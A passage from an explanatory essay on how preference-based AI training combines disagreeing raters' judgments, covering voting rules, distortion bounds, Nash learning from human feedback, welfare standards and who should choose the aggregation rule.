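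A narrower version holds. If a developer combines the judgments of people with different values, describes the result only as an estimate of quality, and offers no other standard for choosing between those judgments, the description makes it hard for anyone to see that there was a choice to evaluate. This can happen without the developer intending it, and publishing the data would not by itself correct it. Accusing the developer of knowingly concealing the choice would require evidence of what the people who built the model knew and what they decided not to publish.

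## What knowing the rule leaves undecided

An auditor could know exactly which aggregation rule a company's training carried out and still be unable to say whether the rule was bad. That judgment depends on how much each reply is worth to people, which comparisons reveal only partly. It also depends on a standard for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and on who is entitled to choose that standard.

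### What comparisons leave out

In the running example, three raters rank the replies B, A, C and two rank them A, C, B. If each reply has a value between 0 and 1 to each rater, very different sets of values fit these rankings.

| Case | Values to each of the three B-first raters | Values to each of the two A-first raters | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | B 1, A 0.9, C 0 | A 1, C 0.5, B 0 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
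| Strong majority | B 1, A 0.1, C 0 | A 0.2, C 0.1, B 0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

If raters always choose the reply they value more, both cases produce the same votes. The Borda count picks A both times and the Copeland rule picks B both times, so each picks the reply with the higher total in only one case. No rule that uses only these votes could pick that reply in both cases.

Inconsistent answers actually help, because people who barely care sometimes pick the other reply. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model:

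P(rater i prefers y to z) = σ( η · ( uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z) ) )

uᵢ(y) is the value of reply y to rater i, and η is the precision, which sets how reliably answers follow values. Gölz and colleagues write the precision as β, but the symbol η, which Halpern and colleagues use, avoids confusion with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At η = 5, a rater who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, while a rater with a gap of 0.1 does so only 62% of the time. In the mild-majority case, B's share of the votes against A would fall from 60% to 38%, which correctly suggests that B's supporters don't feel strongly.

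Even when we know the rule, the votes may not show which option has the higher average value. Suppose a fifth of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and the rest value B at 0.1 and A at 0. At η = 5 the vote is almost exactly tied, although A's average value is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. If we swap the two letters, the vote is still almost tied, but B is worth two and a half times as much as A. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't let us distinguish these two populations.

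This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises with any curve that isn't a straight line, even with two replies.

All of this assumes that a value of 1 means the same thing for every rater. Some economists and philosophers doubt that anyone can compare strength of feeling between people, and in their view the total is undefined, not just unknown.

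### What a second answer would add

If each rater supplies one comparison, a population of indifferent raters looks the same as one split evenly into two passionate camps, because each reply gets half the votes in both. Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish the two populations. At η = 5, indifferent raters would repeat their first answer half the time, and passionate raters about 99% of the time.

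The difference matters to anyone who cares about more than the total. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one reply worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them, favours the first. They show mathematically that one comparison per rater can't support such a choice. Two per rater are enough to work out the whole mixture of rater types, under mild assumptions about how values depend on the features of replies. A developer who knew that mixture could pursue any welfare standard.

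Those assumptions matter. In the tied example, asking each rater about the same pair twice would reveal that some have firmer preferences than others, but not which option the firmer raters prefer, since 31% would choose A both times and 31% would choose B both times. A third answer would help, because 24% would choose A all three times and only 19% would choose B. These figures also assume that raters answer afresh each time, but in practice they may remember their earlier answers.

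Developers often have more information than their training uses. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for example, contains many comparisons from most of its raters, but pooling them discards the record of which comparisons came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues add that how long a rater takes to answer can indicate how strong the preference is.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how badly a method can do when it has only comparisons. A method's distortion is the highest average welfare any policy could achieve divided by the average welfare the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means that some population gets half the average welfare it could have had.

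They prove that if each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many candidate replies. Their proof extends the tied example. A small minority loves one reply, everyone else mildly prefers all the others, and every pair of replies ties. The method can only guess which reply is the valuable one.

If nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, standard training produces a model that gives only the reply with the highest Borda score. The distortion of this method is at most the square of this limit. For large η, it is at least about η, which is twice the limit.

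| Precision η | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable, because reliable answers carry less information about strength.

A different method achieves the best possible guarantee. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developer trains a preference model that takes two replies and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second, instead of giving each reply a single score. Two policies are then trained against each other, each to write the reply that people would prefer. The developer looks for the Nash equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing alone. In practice, the policy plays against earlier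 or current versions of itself.

If one reply beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy gives only that reply, so the five raters would get B. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X by equal margins, the policy gives each reply a third of the time. With a fixed list of replies and no penalty for diverging from the starting model, the equilibrium policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

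The proof of the guarantee is short. For any two values u and v between 0 and 1,

σ( η · (u − v) ) − ½ ≤ η · ( ¼ · u − ℓ · v ), where ℓ = ( σ(η) − ½ ) / η

The number ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. Let u be the value of a reply from the Nash policy and v the value of a reply from the policy with the highest welfare. Averaged over raters and replies, the left side is the Nash policy's win rate against the highest-welfare policy, minus one half. This can't be negative, because a Nash policy never loses on average to any opponent. So ¼ of the Nash policy's welfare is at least ℓ times the highest welfare, and the ratio of the highest welfare to the Nash policy's is at most ¼ / ℓ, which equals the formula above.

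The argument also holds when both policies have to stay close to the starting model. Standard training and direct preference optimisation can do much worse under that requirement. Suppose η = 10 and almost everyone values reply Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while one rater in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the other two replies at 0. If Z is at least 25,000 times as common in the comparison data as X or Y, those two replies are almost always compared with Z and almost always lose. Y's few supporters are enough to give it a slightly better record against Z than X has, so Y gets the higher score. Now suppose the starting model hardly ever writes Z, and the trained model must hardly ever write it either. Training then favours Y over X, although raters value X 500 times as much on average.

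Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with η in this way. If the developer chooses the two replies in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit. But the exponential example needs comparison data very different from what the starting model writes. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the starting model also writes the replies being compared, as it did for InstructGPT.

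### What a worst-case bound doesn't tell

A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result for a particular population. In the mild-majority case with η = 20, B still narrowly beats A, so Nash learning gives only B, for a total of 3.0. Strongly optimised standard training gives A, for a total of 4.7.

A bound on average welfare also leaves out who bears the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, which they hid from the learning methods, and used the ratings afterwards to calculate welfare. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages, education levels and tastes.

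Their own method learns a policy for each of several groups, which can overlap, and gives someone in more than one group a mixture of policies. For each group, they calculated the ratio of its members' welfare to what the best single mixture for that group would have given them. The table shows this ratio for the group that did worst.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
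| The same method, without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, so the theoretical bound on losses was infinite, but the actual losses were modest. With the coffees, both methods that learned one policy for everybody produced higher average welfare than random serving, but several groups, including the worst-off, would have done better with random serving. Random serving did badly with the answers about the sky partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

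The tests were small, and no language model was trained on the comparisons. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, so someone still has to decide which groups deserve a guarantee.

### Standards that conflict

Complete information about everyone's values would not settle which reply should win. In the strong-majority case, B has the higher total and most raters prefer it, but it is worth nothing to the two A-first raters. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off rater would give A about 91% of the time and B the other 9%. Every rater would then get 0.18 on average, and the total would fall from 3.0 to 0.91. In the mild-majority case, the reply with the higher total is not the one most raters prefer.

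Asking people directly for their values creates another conflict. If a developer maximised the total of reported values in the mild-majority case, the three B-first raters could report that A was worth 0 to them instead of 0.9. A's total would fall from 4.7 to 2, and B would win. Doing what a randomly chosen rater wants removes the reason to lie, but the total then averages only 3.68.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such a lottery has no upper limit. The loss can be large when a small group with a very strong preference is opposed by a large majority with a weak one, because the lottery usually follows the majority. They also show that when values are weighted sums of features, a developer can protect people from harm by setting a minimum welfare for each person and maximising total welfare subject to those minimums. This is equivalent to giving extra weight only to the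 people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

To see how much these standards conflict in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from people's choices between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between the possible victims of a self-driving car (the Moral Machine project), and between replies in Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, they reduced each reply to 15 features and kept the 2,387 raters with at least 20 comparisons.

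They then calculated how much total welfare a developer would lose by following a random person instead of maximising the total. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so a margin of 60 points corresponds to a split of 80 to 20.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
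| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

Under idealised conditions, pooled training matches a randomly chosen rater on average, so these figures also suggest how much welfare it might lose. The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. A quarter of the achievable welfare is a lot to lose on chatbot replies, although Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the loss as limited, which it is compared with the unlimited worst case.

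In Community Alignment, some raters did worse than if a coin flip had chosen between the replies. This happened under pooled training, under the random-rater rule and even when the developer maximised total welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare removed these cases, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. The random-rater rule lost welfare overall, but when raters answered very reliably, it produced the smallest differences in welfare between people in all four datasets.

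The estimates vary in quality. For a sample of Moral Machine participants, the fitted preferences had an average loss of 1.005 on new choices, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. Poor estimates can make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% may be too high. The researchers also split each person's answers randomly in half and used each half to estimate how much including that person affected everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for Community Alignment, so it is hard to say which of its raters could be protected only by leaving others much worse off.

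The total depends on the fitted model's questionable assumption that consistent answers indicate strong preferences. A careful rater therefore counts for more than a careless one who cares just as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues also didn't train a language model, so their figures show how far rules can differ on realistic preferences, but users of a real chatbot might notice a larger or smaller difference.

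### Who may choose the rule

If the raters vote on the rule to settle these conflicts, whoever sets the voting threshold can in effect choose the reply. Suppose the five raters know which reply each rule would select. Three would vote for Copeland, which selects B, and two for Borda, which selects A. If a simple majority decides, Copeland wins. If changing the rule requires four votes and the company already uses Borda by pooling its comparisons, Borda stays.

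This regress is less troubling for a rule that covers millions of prompts, though somebody still has to decide who votes and how. People can't easily predict which rule will favour them, so they have more reason to judge each rule on its general merits.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no single voting rule is right for training AI democratically. Mishra wants developers to disclose their rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. Having all developers adopt the same rule would be simplest, but Mishra admits that it isn't obvious how they could agree on one. The theorem doesn't make all rules equally good, however, since people can still have reasons to give up one of its conditions rather than another.

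Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen to question whether a vote should decide everything. Sen's example was a person who wants pink walls when most people would prefer them white. Sen proved that no rule can handle every set of preferences, respect unanimity, and let at least two people each have the final say on a private matter of their own. Mishra concludes that developers should build models for particular groups or tasks instead of one model for everyone.

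In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose giving the public a say at every stage of development, from whether to build a system at all to how it behaves in use. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder and accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages. To prevent experts from overriding the public, they want people to set those weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The proposal is conceptual, and they haven't tested it. It leaves open who appoints the council.

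Developers, users and the public have different kinds of claim to a say in how a chatbot replies. A developer is responsible for what it sells and can reasonably decide how its chatbot sounds. Users live with the replies and know best whether they are useful, but they can often switch to another product. People who never use the chatbot don't have that option. If it gives a landlord bad advice about evicting a tenant, the tenant suffers without having chosen to use it. The public's claim is therefore strongest where replies affect outsiders, and weakest where a setting could let each user decide.

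Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and minimums concentrate power in whoever sets them, but they don't say who that should be. They argue that ordinary training already gives developers this power through the choice of raters, and that their method at least makes the effects of that power visible.

### Rules that developers can replace

Some recent proposals would make the rule a separate part that people can inspect and change. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) is the most complete. The developer builds a personal reward model for each rater from shared components, as other personalisation methods do. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several candidate replies, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. The developer can change the rule without any retraining. When society's values change, the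 developer can add new jurors by collecting a few comparisons from new people.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each person had weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority, and Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand. Juries of 30 voted on replies to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules: plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner.

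In Freedman's results, all four rules chose the same reply in seven of the nine cases where the jurors came from a single century, but in only one of the three cases where the jury mixed centuries. For single-century juries, the choice of jury affected the winner more than the choice of rule did. Replacing the jury with one from another century, while keeping the rule and the question fixed, changed the winner in 32 of 36 possible swaps, whereas replacing the rule while keeping the jury fixed changed it in only 7 of 54. The rule mattered much more for mixed juries, where replacing it changed the winner in 8 of 18 swaps.

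Who voted mattered more than the voting rule in this test, but the juries were centuries apart, and companies choose only among modern raters. Freedman warns that three questions are too few for general conclusions about when the voting rule matters.

### Testing what matters most

A better experiment would vary the rule, the rater pool and the guidelines independently, over a range that companies might use. Researchers could recruit two or three pools of raters, such as contractors who pass a company's screening test and representative samples from two countries. Within each pool, they would randomly assign people to different guidelines, such as putting helpfulness or harmlessness first. Everyone would judge the same pairs of replies to the same prompts. The researchers would record who gave each answer, repeat some questions and ask how strongly people felt.

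The researchers could then apply several rules to the same answers, such as pooled training, majority labels and Nash learning. Three pools, two sets of guidelines and three rules would give 18 combinations. For each, they would train the same starting model several times with different random seeds, keeping the amount of data and the distance from the starting model as equal as possible. Without repeated runs, they could mistake chance differences between models for effects of the rule.

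New participants, including people who don't use chatbots but are affected by their replies, would judge the results without knowing how the researchers had trained each model. The researchers would have to decide in advance what to measure, because the rule with the highest average score might also leave some group worst off. They should also report contested prompts separately, since rules that respect unanimity mostly give the same result when raters agree, and a test full of uncontested prompts would make the choice of rule look unimportant.

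Earlier experiments have covered only parts of this design. Ali and colleagues, for example, varied the raters and the treatment of disagreement but not the guidelines. Freedman's results suggest that the rule will matter more in a diverse pool than in a uniform one, so the analysis should estimate its effect separately for each pool. If changing the rule made less difference than retraining with a new random seed, even on contested prompts, an auditor would do better to ask who the raters were and what the company told them.
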